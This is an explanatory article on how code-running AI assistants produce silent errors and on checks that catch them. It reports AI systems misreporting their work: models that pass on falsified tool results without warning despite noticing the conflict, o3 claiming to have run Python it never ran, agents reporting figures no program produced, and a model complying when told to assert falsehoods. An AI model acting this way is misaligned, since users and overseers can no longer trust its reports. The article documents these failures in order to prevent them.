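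For each problem, the software chose a percentage *p* between 1 and 100 and calculated the false value in one of two ways:

false value = true value × (1 + *p*/100), or true value ÷ (1 + *p*/100)

In half of the problems it also reversed the sign. With *p* = 25, a true result of 240 could become 300, 192, −300 or −192.

On average, the models gave the false number as their final answer in 35.5% of cases. The rate was still 33.5% when the researchers counted only problems that a model could solve without any tool, which excluded those that were too hard for it. The rate varied widely between models, as these six show.

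| Model | Correct without a tool | False result passed on, all problems | False result passed on, problems it could solve alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer-30B | 93.0% | 4.9% | 4.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 94.0% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
| Gemma 4-31B | 83.4% | 20.4% | 14.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 85.3% | 48.4% | 42.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 93.1% | 48.8% | 49.1% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 93.6% | 60.4% | 60.2% |

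Skill at arithmetic does not explain why some models passed on false results more often than others. Muse Glimmer-30B and GPT-5.4-nano were about equally good at arithmetic without a tool, but GPT-5.4-nano did so about 12 times as often.

The models still passed on 24.5% of the false values in a second version with much larger errors, where the values were between about two and 101 times too large or too small. They caught wrong signs more easily, but when the sign was right, they passed on roughly half of the false results, even for problems they could solve alone. They were also misled more often on powers and logarithms than on addition and remainders, perhaps because powers and logarithms are harder to estimate.

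The tool fault in this experiment is artificial, and a model is normally right to prefer the interpreter's result to its own. The 14 models solved 85.3% of the problems on average without a tool, while six of them scored 99.8% with a working one. The experiment is mainly useful for showing what models do when they have reason to doubt a result.

When models pass on a false number from a tool, they mostly don't warn the user. The researchers could read the full reasoning of two Qwen3 models. In the runs where these models passed on a false number, they had mentioned a conflict in their reasoning in 88% and 96% of cases, and had written down the correct value in 73% and 64%. A model could therefore work out 240, receive 300 from the tool and report 300 without comment. Across the tests with code and similar tests with web search, only 4.2% of the answers that contained false content included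 a warning. Excluding Muse Glimmer-30B, the share was 1.5%.

A simple classifier trained on the internal activity of three open models, recorded just after the first tool result, could distinguish true outputs from falsified ones almost perfectly. The models therefore had information about the fault that often did not affect their answers. Strengthening this signal generally made the models pass on fewer false results, but at the strongest setting they also made more mistakes with correct ones.

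The source of a false output also seems to affect whether models repeat it. Six models repeated 40.2% of false outputs when they came from the code tool, but only 1.8% when the same outputs were in the user's message. The source may not explain all of the difference, because the models' access to tools and the form of the conversation also differed.

Instructions helped to some extent. The researchers tried three with the same six models.

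| Instruction | False result passed on | Accuracy with correct results |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.2% | 99.8% |
| Compare the result with your own knowledge | 31.2% | 100.0% |
| Verify conflicting results by using the tool again | 30.4% | 99.9% |
| Report conflicts and explain the answer | 38.6% | 99.9% |

The instruction to verify worked best, but the models still passed on nearly a third of the false results. The software falsified every output, which limited what verification could achieve, because running the code again could not return the true number. With a real interpreter, a second program written differently might expose the mistake. The instruction to report conflicts may also have helped more than the table shows, because a false answer counted as passed on even if it came with a warning.

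The models repeated 21.5% of the false results on GSM-Hard, the word problems with large numbers from the PAL study, which are closer to ordinary questions. In another test, six models had to find a fact with one tool and use it in a calculation with a second. Their accuracy was above 98% when the tools returned correct results, but fell to between 20% and 26% when the researchers falsified both outputs.

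Yang and colleagues did not run the code test with the strongest models available. They tested four stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, with falsified web search results, and the models accepted the false content about half the time. Models may be more sceptical of false arithmetic, which they can check themselves, than of false facts.

### Results that no code produced

A model can also claim to have run code when it has not. In April 2025 the research lab Transluce published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, about an early version of OpenAI's o3. The model had no code tool in these tests, but it repeatedly claimed to have run Python. In one conversation it gave the user a large number and claimed to have used a program to check that it was prime. When the user pointed out that it wasn't, o3 blamed a copying error. In another conversation, it claimed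 to have run code on a laptop outside ChatGPT.

Language models easily produce such claims because their training text contains many passages in which programmers describe running code and give the output. Transluce suggested another cause that applies to follow-up questions. OpenAI removed o3's earlier reasoning from the context between messages, so when a user asked how o3 had reached an answer, the model no longer had that reasoning and could only write a plausible account.

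The released version of o3, a model no longer in use, could run Python, according to OpenAI's system card (the document in which a developer publishes test results for a new model). A working code tool removes one reason for inventing results, but a reader can't tell from the sentence "I checked this with Python" whether a program ran.

By 2026 Anthropic was testing its models for "input hallucination", which includes making up the contents of files and pretending to have a tool (*Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy*, 2026). When earlier Claude models lacked a tool, they often wrote out both a call to it and the result, as if a database had replied, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview instead explained that it lacked the tool and offered an alternative.

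Mythos Preview avoided inventing anything on 84.8% of test prompts that called for an ability it lacked, compared with 61.8% for the best earlier model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The prompts were meant to provoke invention, so it should happen less often with ordinary requests.

A harness can tell a real result from an invented one because it adds the real results to the context itself, while invented results are part of the model's text. The user can tell them apart only if the application displays them differently.

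Another of Anthropic's tests measures how honestly models summarise code. Digital Applied (2026), citing Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, reports a 4.6% rate of dishonest summaries, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. This improvement may not extend to answers about data. However, Anthropic found that the later Mythos 5.1 was more likely than recent Claude models to comply when a system prompt (the standing instructions from whoever runs the application) told it to assert something it knew to be false.

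Invented results may be more common when the code fails but the user still expects a report. *DSAEval* (2026) tested 13 models on a benchmark of 641 data-science problems, in which an agent runs code in a notebook and then writes a report. Its developers read a selection of the failed runs, especially those involving images and text. Some reports gave accuracy figures or model settings that no program had successfully produced. For example, an agent whose training program crashed might still report an accuracy of 94%. The developers don't give a rate, so the finding shows that this happens but not how often.

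One of their published evaluations shows why a rate would be hard to measure. The model MiMo-V2-Flash had to forecast a time series and calculate its average error. It reported 77.28%, while the reference answer was 2.62%. A second model, which graded the report, wrote that the code had not produced the reported figures, and then, in the next sentences, that the code had calculated them. The first model had apparently made a very poor forecast and reported it accurately, but the grader confused a wrong result with an invented one.

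In time-series tests by Rechtorík and colleagues, agents with code misinterpreted computed results much more often than they invented numbers. GPT-OSS-120B, which classified the answers, found a misinterpreted result in 32% to 33% of those from agents with code. It found numbers that appeared in neither the data nor the code's output in about 0% of answers. The agents only had to choose an answer, so this pattern may not hold for tasks that require a written report with figures.

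An answer can also be baseless even if it contains no invented numbers. In one of these tests, an agent had to decide whether two series of measurements were correlated, but its Python code kept failing with syntax errors. It decided to "assume that the correlation is positive" and chose that answer. When agents could reach the data only by running code, they based 6.4% of their answers on something other than the code. They got 42.0% of those answers right, compared with 63.7% overall.

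### Error messages that become stories

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes failures in a personal assistant that had been in continuous use since March 2026. The assistant ran about 40 scheduled jobs, such as collecting notes and sending its owner a daily digest. Over eight weeks, Wu documented 22 incidents in which something failed but the automatic checks showed no problem. In four of them, the assistant delivered made-up content.

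One of these began when a single malformed character in a note caused a request to a language model to fail, and the program printed an error message. Another part of the system was storing everything the program printed as data. That night, a model received a set of these error messages with an instruction to find themes across different subjects. It wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", and the assistant sent this to its owner as a normal digest.

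The most important repair was tiny. Programs have two output channels, one for results and one for error messages, and this program had used the first for both. In simplified form:

```bash
# Before: the message goes to the results channel and is stored as data
echo "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON"

# After: ">&2" sends it to the error channel
echo "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON" >&2
```

The model could not reliably identify its input as a fault report, because its instructions presented the text as notes. Two of the other incidents also involved text in the wrong place. In one, a system alert had been saved in the chat history, and the model answered an unrelated question with instructions for changing the computer's security settings. In the other, the model received a list of research papers as background and wrote an announcement that the owner's project had released a new version. In the fourth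 incident, a request to a model failed, and a simple backup program, rather than a model, filled the weekly review with leftover headings and recorded the job as a success.

Assistants that run code for a user are better protected against the first kind of mistake when the harness returns error text separately from the output, as Anthropic's does. However, the model's own program can hide an error before the harness sees it. Suppose the shop's refunds are in a separate payment service, and the model writes:

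```python
try:
    refunds = load_refunds("2026-11")
except Exception:
    refunds = []        # if anything goes wrong, use an empty list

print(len(refunds))
```

If the payment service is unavailable, the program prints 0 and ends normally. The model may then write that there were no refunds in November. The number matches the output exactly, but it means that the program got no data.

Wu describes a real case of this confusion. Backups to an external disk failed for 60 days, and the programs meant to find the cause kept returning nothing because the operating system was blocking them. The assistant recorded the empty output as normal. Wu later changed the programs to record a refusal separately from an empty result.

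People found about 70% of the 22 incidents by reading what the assistant had sent. The system's 4,286 automated tests caught almost none, partly because a fault that a test caught in time never became an incident. Wu ran the system and classified the incidents with help from Claude, which also drafted the paper. The proportions may differ for other assistants, but the cases show how an assistant can turn an ordinary fault into a confident message.

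### Can these failures be prevented?

Software can prevent copying errors by inserting the numbers itself. The model writes a sentence with a placeholder, and an ordinary program fills in the value:

```python
result = {"average": 80}
sentence = "The average order value in November was {average}."

print(sentence.format(**result))
# The average order value in November was 80.
```

The model never writes the digits, so it can't change them. In the Chicago study, this method would have reproduced all 849 numbers exactly. If a calculation fails and `average` has no value, the program stops with an error instead of producing a sentence.

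The text around the placeholder can still overstate the result or name the wrong month. The model could also type a number itself instead of using the placeholder. A harness could reject any digits the model types, but it would also have to reject harmless ones, such as the year. None of the studies described here tested this method, so its effect on answer quality is unknown.

Rao and colleagues propose a less restrictive safeguard, in which software checks that every number in the answer appears in the rows the query returned. This check would have caught 2,158,806. It would also raise false alarms when the model sensibly rounds a figure or correctly calculates the difference between two rows. *DSAEval* calls for reports in which every figure and conclusion can be traced to code that ran, which requires a record of the computation.

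A simpler measure is to show the executed result beside the text. The harness can copy a table straight from the interpreter to the screen, so the user receives the figures without the model rewriting them. For the shop owner, the display might look like this:

| Average order value | Orders counted | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 3 | November 2026 |

If the text beside this table gave the average as 88, readers could see the conflict. If no code had run, there would be no table to support the model's claim. But the table would not reveal a faulty program. If the query included the refunded order, the text and the table would both give an average of 110, and the agreement might make the number look more trustworthy. The order count would be 4 instead of 3, but only an owner who knew how many paid orders to expect could notice the error. The method also depends on readers comparing the text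 with the table.

When the harness shortens a result, it should label it, for example with "rows 1–10 of 14" if it passes on ten of 14 rows. Pandas similarly prints the full number of rows and columns below a table it has shortened. With this label, the model can write that 14 customers returned something and name the first ten as examples. If the user asked for a count, having the program calculate it is safer than having the model count rows. The written answer should also include the label, because a user who sees ten names cannot otherwise know that four are missing.

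Labelling the data can also help the model interpret it. After the incidents in his assistant, Wu labelled each piece of text with its source and how far to trust it. He also instructed the models not to invent facts, and included examples of sentences the assistant had previously made up. In one daily job, the kinds of unsupported claim he targeted fell by 53% to 92%. There was no comparison group, and other repairs were under way at the same time, so the labels and instructions may not explain the whole drop. Wu treats instructions as the last safeguard, after keeping error messages out of the data.

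## Which automatic checks catch wrong answers?

Automatic checks can catch many errors that show up in the data, such as a join that multiplies rows or a filter value that doesn't exist. They catch far fewer misunderstandings of the question. An assistant can also refuse questions it might get wrong, but it will then refuse some it would have answered correctly.

| Approach | What the software compares | Error it can catch | Error it can miss |
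|---|---|---|---|
| Checking each operation | The code with the data | A join that pairs every row with every other row | Counting refunded orders |
| Recording the intended computation | The code with a written plan | A median where the plan calls for an average | A plan that misreads the question |
| Answering only from approved definitions | The question with the definitions | "Revenue", when the company defines two kinds | A mistake in a definition |
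| Confidence scores | The answer with other attempts or a second opinion | A random slip | A misreading that every attempt repeats |

### Running without an error

The simplest check is whether the code ran. Richardson (2026), in *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?*, tested this and other possible warning signs on GPT-4o-mini's answers to 800 BIRD questions. Richardson scored each sign by how often it would rank a randomly chosen correct query above a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect sign would score 100%. Whether the query ran and returned rows scored 50%, the same as guessing.

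Error messages may also help less than they seem to. In *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?*, Necula (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 on 30 questions about European statistics, three times each, under four conditions. In two of the conditions, Claude could retry up to twice if the program failed visibly.

| What Claude received | Programs that ran, of 90 | Right answers, of 90 |
|---|---|---|
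| The question | 71 | 25 |
| The question and a description of the dataset | 69 | 46 |
| The same, with retries and error messages | 90 | 69 |
| The same, with retries but no error messages | 87 | 69 |

Claude did as well when it was given the original request again as when it was told what had gone wrong. A description of the dataset that explained its codes and units made a clearer difference, cutting the number of answers with wrong filters from 39 to 4.

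When the model received error messages, all 90 programs ran, but 21 answers were still wrong. Fifteen of these failed on the form or unit of the result, so probably fewer than 21 had a wrong number. The model might do better with extended reasoning, which Necula switched off.

### Checking each operation as it runs

Yan and colleagues built RADAR after auditing 580 failed runs of DS-STAR. It examines the steps of an analysis while the agent is still working. When an ordinary agent writes a block of Python, the harness can detect little more than whether the code ran. In RADAR, the agent must submit each step as one of eight types of operation, such as loading a table, inspecting a column or running an SQL query. For a query, it must also name the input tables and the result. RADAR records the columns and row counts of every table, so it can compare a new query with these records.

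Suppose the shop's agent filters orders by `status = 'completed'`, but the shop uses "paid" instead. Whether RADAR rejects the query depends on how much of the `status` column it has read.

| What RADAR has seen of the `status` column | What it does |
|---|---|
| The first ten rows, which contain "paid" and "refunded" | Runs the query, because "completed" could appear further down |
| A complete list of the values: "paid", "refunded" and "pending" | Rejects the query and sends the agent the list |

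RADAR counts a list of a column's values as complete only if the column has between 1 and *τ* distinct values, where *τ* is RADAR's limit, and the list contains exactly those values. This rule prevents RADAR from rejecting a valid filter because of a partial preview. The check applies to simple filters on text columns, and RADAR skips queries it can't analyse.

Some results are suspicious but not clearly wrong. When a query with a filter or join returns no rows, RADAR sends the agent information about the values involved and lets it decide what to do. This seems sensible, because an empty result can be correct. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, found that when GPT-5.1's final query returned nothing, the answer was right at most 6.5% of the time on BIRD but 73.0% on Spider.

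Yan and colleagues ran RADAR and DS-STAR on the same 1,054 tasks with the same inexpensive model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| | DS-STAR | RADAR |
|---|---|---|
| Silent errors | 405 | 289 |
| Tasks with no result | 84 | 24 |
| Transformation errors, share of delivered results | 12.4% | 3.7% |
| Scope errors, share of delivered results | 17.6% | 15.6% |

RADAR greatly reduced transformation errors because software can often detect them by comparing the result with its inputs. For example, two tables of five rows might produce a table of 25, or a year might disappear after a join.

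Scope errors usually leave no such evidence. "Refunded" is a real value in the `status` column, so a query that includes refunded orders is valid. It is wrong only because the owner asked to exclude them. RADAR leaves interpreting the question to the model.

The checks accounted for only part of the improvement. RADAR also gives the agent relevant extracts from the files before it starts. Switching off the checks and the repairs that follow them raised silent errors from 289 to 377, while removing the extracts instead raised them to 409. On the easy DABStep tasks, RADAR scored 80.6%, below DS-STAR's 86.1%.

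Automatic checks also missed wrong answers in factory simulation. In *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (2026), agents made 243 attempts to build computer models of factories. Thirty of these models ran normally but gave wrong answers. Checking that each model could be built and run caught none of them, while eight checks on how the models behaved flagged 16 of the 30. The behavioural checks missed cases where the agent had misread the specification.

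In half of the 30 errors, the agent stopped two workstations during the operator's break but did not stop the operator, so the software counted the break as work. It reported that the operator was busy 94% of the time, when the right figure was 88%.

### Comparing the code with a written plan

A query can fit the data perfectly, return the right number and still do the wrong calculation. Suppose the model answers the shop owner's question about the average order value with this query, in a database engine that has a `MEDIAN` function:

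```sql
SELECT MEDIAN(amount)
FROM orders
WHERE status = 'paid'
  AND month = '2026-11';
```

The median is the middle value when the amounts are in order. The paid orders were 60, 80 and 100, so the median is 80, the same as the average. If the shop found another paid order of 400 from November, the average would rise to 160 but the median only to 90.

*Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (August 2026) proposes that assistants record the intended computation in an "execution contract". The model fills in the contract before or alongside the query, and ordinary software compares the two. For the shop, it might contain:

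| Part of the contract | Entry |
|---|---|
| Table | `orders` |
| Filters | `status` is "paid", `month` is "2026-11" |
| Calculation | Total of `amount` divided by the number of orders |
| Grouping | None |
| Assumption | "November" means November 2026 |

The software would reject the median query because the contract specifies an average. It can also check whether the tables and columns exist, whether the query applies every filter, and whether the written answer follows from the result. The paper recommends that the model normally write the contract before it sees the values in the data. Otherwise, it could write a contract to fit a result it has already seen.

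The contract helps only if the model interprets the question correctly. If it interprets "order value" as spending per customer, it will probably write that definition in the contract too. The query will then match the contract even though both are wrong.

The paper also proposes a measure of how often right answers come from faulty computations:

rate = correct answers with an invalid computation ÷ all correct answers

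In the test, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 100 questions from BIRD Mini-Dev under three sets of instructions. The researchers scored the answers by execution accuracy. A checker then compared each query's operations, such as joins, filters and calculations, with those of BIRD's reference query.

| Instructions | Correct answers | Correct answers with an invalid computation | 95% confidence interval |
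|---|---|---|---|
| Write SQL | 20 | 11 (55.0%) | 31.5–76.9% |
| Summarise the operations, then write SQL | 22 | 13 (59.1%) | 36.4–79.3% |
| Write a contract, then SQL | 24 | 11 (45.8%) | 25.6–67.2% |

These results can't show whether contracts help. The lowest and highest rates differ by only two invalid computations, and the intervals overlap almost completely.

The rates are also unreliable. The checker sometimes rejects a valid query because it is written differently from the reference. BIRD's references are a bigger problem, since an audit found errors in more than half of the Mini-Dev examples. An answer marked correct may therefore match a wrong reference, and a computation marked invalid may be better than the reference's. The model's accuracy of 20% to 24% was also far below that of leading systems on BIRD, so the figures are weak evidence about current assistants.

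### Answering only from approved definitions

Some systems don't let the model write SQL at all. *Never the Number* (Zhelun Wu, 2026) describes one for sales staff that Wu led at Apple between 2021 and 2024. Employees who knew the data wrote a few thousand question templates in advance, each linked to the right table and calculation. For the shop, one template might be "What was the average order value in [month]?", with SQL that always leaves out refunds.

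A language model helped work out what the user wanted and phrase the reply. Ordinary software matched the request to a template and asked the user to confirm the question. It then built the query by fixed rules and ran it. If no template fitted, the system suggested similar questions it could answer.

The system could also detect questions with no single right answer. Suppose a user asks for total sales at "premium" and "standard" stores in one city, and some stores have both labels. Adding the two totals would count those stores' sales twice. A model writing its own SQL might do this without warning the user, whereas the template system asked the user to choose one label at a time.

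Wu gives no accuracy figures and never measured how often the system declined a question. A mistake in a template would produce the same wrong answer every time. Wu advises against this design for analysts who can read SQL and explore data with new questions, because a system limited to prepared questions would mostly hinder them. The team eventually moved to an agent that wrote its own queries, although the database still did the arithmetic.

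Software can cover more questions if it combines approved definitions instead of choosing among complete queries. *Bounded Semantic Planning and Deterministic Compilation for Reliable Enterprise Text-to-SQL* (Ai, 2026) tested this on an insurance database where the same table links each policy to the customer who holds it and the agent who sold it, and a code shows each person's role. A model writing SQL could easily omit the role filter and mix up customers with agents.

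In Ai's system, the model selects terms such as "policy holder" and "total premiums" from a list, but it can't name a table or write a join. A compiler, which is ordinary software, turns the selection into SQL and adds the role filter. When a question involves several totals, the compiler calculates each one separately before joining them. This prevents the kind of double counting that occurred when the shop sent one order in two parcels. If the definitions don't cover a question, the system refuses to answer.

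Ai compared the system with the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna, writing SQL from a description of the tables. Each answered 38 questions three times.

| | Model writes the SQL | Model selects, compiler writes the SQL |
|---|---|---|
| Questions right in all three runs | 21 | 37 |
| Wrong answers, of 114 runs | 29 | 0 |
| Right only by coincidence, of 114 runs | 7 | 0 |
| Refusals, of 114 runs | 0 | 1 |

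GPT-4o judged the answers that software couldn't settle, and it identified the seven coincidences from the structure of the queries.

Ai's method of comparison favours the new system. Ai developed the compiler while looking at the test questions, so it may do worse on new ones. The model that wrote its own SQL also didn't receive the business definitions, which might have prevented some of its errors. Ai left out six questions after seeing the results, mainly because of faulty reference answers or incompatible SQL. With those included, the new system got 38 of 44 questions right in all three runs, compared with 22 for the model that wrote its own SQL.

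The single refusal also understates the drawback of this approach, because Ai had prepared definitions for this set of questions. The software company dbt tested its own system on 11 questions from the same benchmark with only basic definitions. Ai reports that the system scored 72.7% overall. It answered the questions its definitions covered but not the others. A company would have to write such definitions for every subject its staff might ask about and keep them up to date.

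### Rules for when to answer

*Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (Lee, 2026) describes QueryProof, a system in which a model writes SQL but fixed rules decide whether the user gets an answer. QueryProof compares the terms in a question with a list of the company's definitions. "Gross revenue" matches one definition, so the system continues, but "revenue" matches two, so it asks the user which one they mean. It declines questions about periods or concepts that the database doesn't cover. After a query runs, QueryProof checks that the query used the required filters and dates and that the result contains no impossible values.

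Lee tested QueryProof on 80 tasks with two artificial company databases. Forty had a correct answer in the data, and for most of the others the right response was to refuse or to ask the user a question. QueryProof used a small model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and could pass difficult cases to a larger one.

| What QueryProof did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Gave a right answer | 24 |
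| Gave a wrong answer to an answerable question | 0 |
| Declined an answerable question | 12 |
| Asked an unnecessary question about an answerable task | 4 |
| Answered when it should have declined or asked | 13 |

QueryProof failed to answer 16 of the 40 answerable questions, and 13 of its 37 answers were still unwarranted. A 32-billion-parameter model working without the rules or definitions gave unwarranted or wrong answers much more often, in 75.4% of the answers it returned. The two systems did equally well on the 32 ordinary questions, so QueryProof's advantage came entirely from questions with unclear terms, missing data or outdated columns.

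The record of no wrong answers to answerable questions does not rule out a 10% error rate, because a system with that rate would still have about an 8% chance of getting 24 answers in a row right. In earlier tests, 14 of 86 answers that passed all of QueryProof's checks were wrong, and in another set 8 of 24 were. The checks were better at accepting correct queries, and rejected none of 140 known to be right.

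Lee also found that the agent's word list contained phrases that could only have come from the test questions. Lee removed them before the test, but knowledge of the questions may still have helped with other design choices.

Rules for refusing questions need testing on valid questions too. The filter in the Chicago crime study rejected eight valid questions in every run. Leaving the decision to the model can be worse. When Lee let QueryProof's model choose between competing definitions, the model answered a few clear questions that the rules had held up unnecessarily, but it also gave unwarranted answers to four times as many ambiguous ones.

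### Confidence scores

A confidence score estimates how likely an answer is to be right, so the assistant can withhold answers with low scores. The score can come from the model's own probabilities, from agreement among repeated attempts, or from another model that reviews the query. Richardson compared these signals on the same BIRD questions.

| Signal | How often it ranks a right query above a wrong one |
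|---|---|
| The query runs and returns rows | 50% |
| Repeated attempts return the same result | 61% |
| The model gave the query a high probability | 67% |
| Repeated attempts produce identical SQL | 68% |
| GPT-4o judges the query | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 judges the query | 78% |
| Both judges combined | 82% |

The judges did better because they could consider whether the query answered the question. Combining them helped because they often made different mistakes.

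Even with the best score, the assistant at one setting answered only 27% of the questions, and 24% of those answers were wrong. GPT-4o-mini, the old and inexpensive model that wrote the queries, got only 45% of the questions right before filtering, so a stronger model would leave fewer errors to filter out.

Asking a model to rate its own work was much less useful. GPT-4o-mini reviewed and revised its queries, then gave 99% of them a confidence rating of 90% or more, but only 47% were right.

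Venkat and Anjali tested a score designed for a commercial assistant from the company they founded. The original score combined checks on tables, joins and numbers, a model's criticism of the written answer, and agreement among five attempts. It often withheld correct answers because the text around them contained unsupported comments. In one case, GPT-5.1 wrote that a superpower "appears frequently in the dataset" after counting only that superpower.

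The researchers then wrote a simpler rule based on how many of the assistant's five attempts return the same result. The assistant shows an answer normally if at least four agree, adds a warning if three agree, and withholds it otherwise. The researchers tested this rule on Spider with and without additional checks. GPT-5.1 had answered 910 of the questions correctly and 73 incorrectly.

| Score | Right answers withheld | Wrong answers withheld | Wrong answers shown without a warning |
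|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 446 (49.0%) | 40 | 30 |
| Agreement with checks | 80 (8.8%) | 26 | 31 |
| Agreement alone | 34 (3.7%) | 26 | 40 |

The original score withheld almost half of the right answers. The simpler rule withheld far fewer, but most of the wrong answers still reached the user. Adding checks to the agreement rule withheld 46 more right answers and no more wrong ones, though it put warnings on nine more wrong answers. Another model, GPT-5.4, graded the answers as right or wrong, and people confirmed only ten of its grades.

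The same checks had done well in an artificial test, in which the researchers planted 480 errors of eight kinds in right answers. The original score withheld all 240 answers with errors that fixed rules could detect, such as tables that didn't exist and joins between unrelated columns. For the four kinds that required a model's judgement, it withheld between 70% and 90%. But on BIRD, it withheld only 43.7% of GPT-5.1's own wrong answers, along with 35.7% of its right ones. Real errors are often valid queries that answer a different question, so a test with planted errors can make a check look far more effective than it is.

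Checking whether several attempts agree can't catch a mistake that the model makes every time. In 40 of the 73 wrong answers on Spider, at least four of the five attempts returned the same wrong result. Venkat and Anjali describe a similar problem in a database of hazardous materials. When someone asked how much water had been used, the assistant reported the weight of stored products that contained water. It gave a suitable answer only after an expert supplied a definition of "usage". Five attempts also cost about five times as much as one.

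A different model may make different mistakes, so disagreement between two models can help flag wrong answers. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same Spider questions once each, and its result differed from GPT-5.1's on 28.0% of them. GPT-5.1 was right on 81.0% of those questions, compared with 92.6% overall, which implies that it was right about 97% of the time when the models agreed. Withholding every answer on which they disagreed would have stopped roughly 50 of the 73 wrong answers, but also about 220 right ones. Showing those answers with a warning would keep the right ones available, but the user would have to decide which to trust.

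## Can the person who asked check the answer?

The person who asked can usually check the answer only in part. People use a code-running assistant because they can't write the code themselves, so they are also the least able to review it. In one study, marketing and sales staff missed serious flaws in analyses even after researchers explained the analyses to them in plain language. In another, students who could read SQL missed most of the errors when they judged a long query as a whole. They found nearly all of them when the query was split into smaller pieces, but this took time and still required knowing SQL.

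### Four things to check

A user can check four things, and each requires a different skill.

| What to check | Skill needed | What the shop owner might find |
|---|---|---|
| The code | Reading SQL or Python | The line that leaves out refunds is missing |
| The data | Reading a table and knowing how the shop records orders | A refunded order among the rows used |
| The assumptions | Knowing what the question meant | "November" refers to the wrong year |
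| The plausibility of the result | Knowing what the figure usually is | An average of 8,000, when most orders are below 200 |

Only the first requires programming, and the owner probably knows more than the assistant about the other three. But the owner can check the data and the assumptions only if the assistant shows them. If it shows only the answer, the owner can judge only whether the number is plausible, and an incorrect average of 110 looks as plausible as the correct 80.

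Even people who work with code often rely on weak checks. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) classified about 500 accounts of how scientists check code written by AI. In 52.8% of them, the scientist ran the code to see whether it worked, but Richardson's test showed that a successful run is little evidence that the answer is right. Only 22.5% of the accounts mentioned examining the output, 19.4% reading the code and 7.5% comparing the result with a known one.

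*Vibe Analysis* (2026) reports similar habits among 18 people who make data visualisations. Eight looked for visible errors, five checked a few data points, five checked summary figures such as the minimum and maximum, and two read the code. Checking the maximum would reveal an order of 80,000, but not an order of 100 that the program had counted twice.

Checking data also requires some analytical skill. In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2024) observed 22 analysts using a tool that showed explanations, code, charts and interactive tables. The analysts often checked the data quickly, but they had to understand sums, averages and counts to tell whether the AI had grouped it correctly.

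### Marketing and sales staff

In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) studied ten people who couldn't review code. They worked in marketing, sales or business development and used marketing data at least monthly, but had no professional experience of programming or data science. Each reviewed eight analyses of 27 weeks of data from a fictional TV company.

The open model Llama 3.1 70B wrote and ran the code. Participants saw only an explanation of its methods and results, which the researchers had corrected wherever it did not match the code.

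In the study, a note on every task warned participants that the AI often made mistakes, and they had to restate the AI's method in their own words before listing the flaws. The three best reviewers earned a $6 bonus on top of the $8 payment. Even so, participants did not find any flaw consistently, and all ten missed some flaws that could lead to a bad decision.

Spotting many of these flaws required no technical knowledge. One task was to find how much sales would rise if the company chose the best price between $800 and $1,200, but the analysis tested only $1,000. Five of the ten participants noticed. Another analysis, meant to explain sudden peaks in sales, did not consider holidays. Most participants missed this, although they worked in marketing or sales.

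Participants were better at noticing a wrong step than a missing one. This matters because silent errors often come from something the code leaves out, such as a filter for refunds.

In a second survey, Virk and Liu gave 18 new participants explanations divided into numbered steps. Half of the explanations also listed two alternatives for each step. Eight of nine people noticed the pricing flaw when the explanation had only numbered steps, but only four of nine noticed it when the explanation also listed alternatives. Numbered steps made little difference to how often people noticed the other flaws.

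Participants who saw the alternatives found the most flaws on four of the eight tasks, but most of those flaws were unrelated to the alternatives, so these participants may just have read more carefully. On three other tasks, they found fewer flaws than participants who saw only the steps, and two people complained that the alternatives were too technical. The differences in flaws found are uncertain because only nine people did each version of each task.

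The participants might do better with their own company's data, where they know what to expect. Several also wanted charts or concrete figures, which the explanations didn't include.

### People who can read SQL

In *Optimizing Query Decomposition for Reliable Validation*, Zhang, Roy and Yang (2026) tested 20 students who had taken a database course. Without help from AI, each student judged two queries written by a language model. One query appeared whole. The researchers' software, DecoVal, divided the other into smaller queries, called blocks, and gave each block a short description of what it should do.

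Suppose a question concerns orders for less than 20% of the average quantity of the same product. One block should calculate the limit for a given product, but the model has written this (simplified from the paper's example):

```sql
-- Purpose: return 20% of the average quantity for a given product
SELECT 0.2 * AVG(quantity)
FROM order_items;
```

The code doesn't filter by product, so it averages across all products. In a long query, a reader could easily assume this was a sensible choice. The mistake is much easier to see when the code appears next to a statement of its purpose.

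| | Whole query | Blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong queries rejected | 4 of 11 | 10 of 11 |
| Correct queries accepted | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Median time on a wrong query | 8 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Median time on a correct query | 16 minutes | 12 minutes |

In nine of the ten rejections, students using the blocks also found the error or a step that used its result. One error was a query that returned only one of several tied rows. Another was a division that dropped the decimals from an average.

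The improvement is large, but the test included only four different wrong queries. The students also had to read SQL in both versions, so the result doesn't show that blocks would help the shop owner. Few people would spend 12 minutes checking an answer that took the assistant seconds to produce.

Checking a query in blocks can also miss mistakes in how the steps fit together. When Zhang and colleagues had a model do the checking, it found 13 errors in whole queries that it missed when it checked them in blocks. In one, each block looked correct on its own, but a join kept unmatched rows and a later step turned them into extra results.

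### What interfaces show instead of code

Since at least 2023, researchers have tried to let people check answers without reading code. *What It Wants Me To Say* (Liu, Sarkar and colleagues, 2023) describes a spreadsheet tool that restates the generated code in ordinary language. ColDeco, another spreadsheet tool from that year, shows intermediate results in extra columns. In an example from *Co-audit* (2023), a program builds a person's initials from three names. An extra column shows the first two initials joined, so a user can see at which stage a row goes wrong. Virk and Liu cite evidence that such columns help people diagnose faults.

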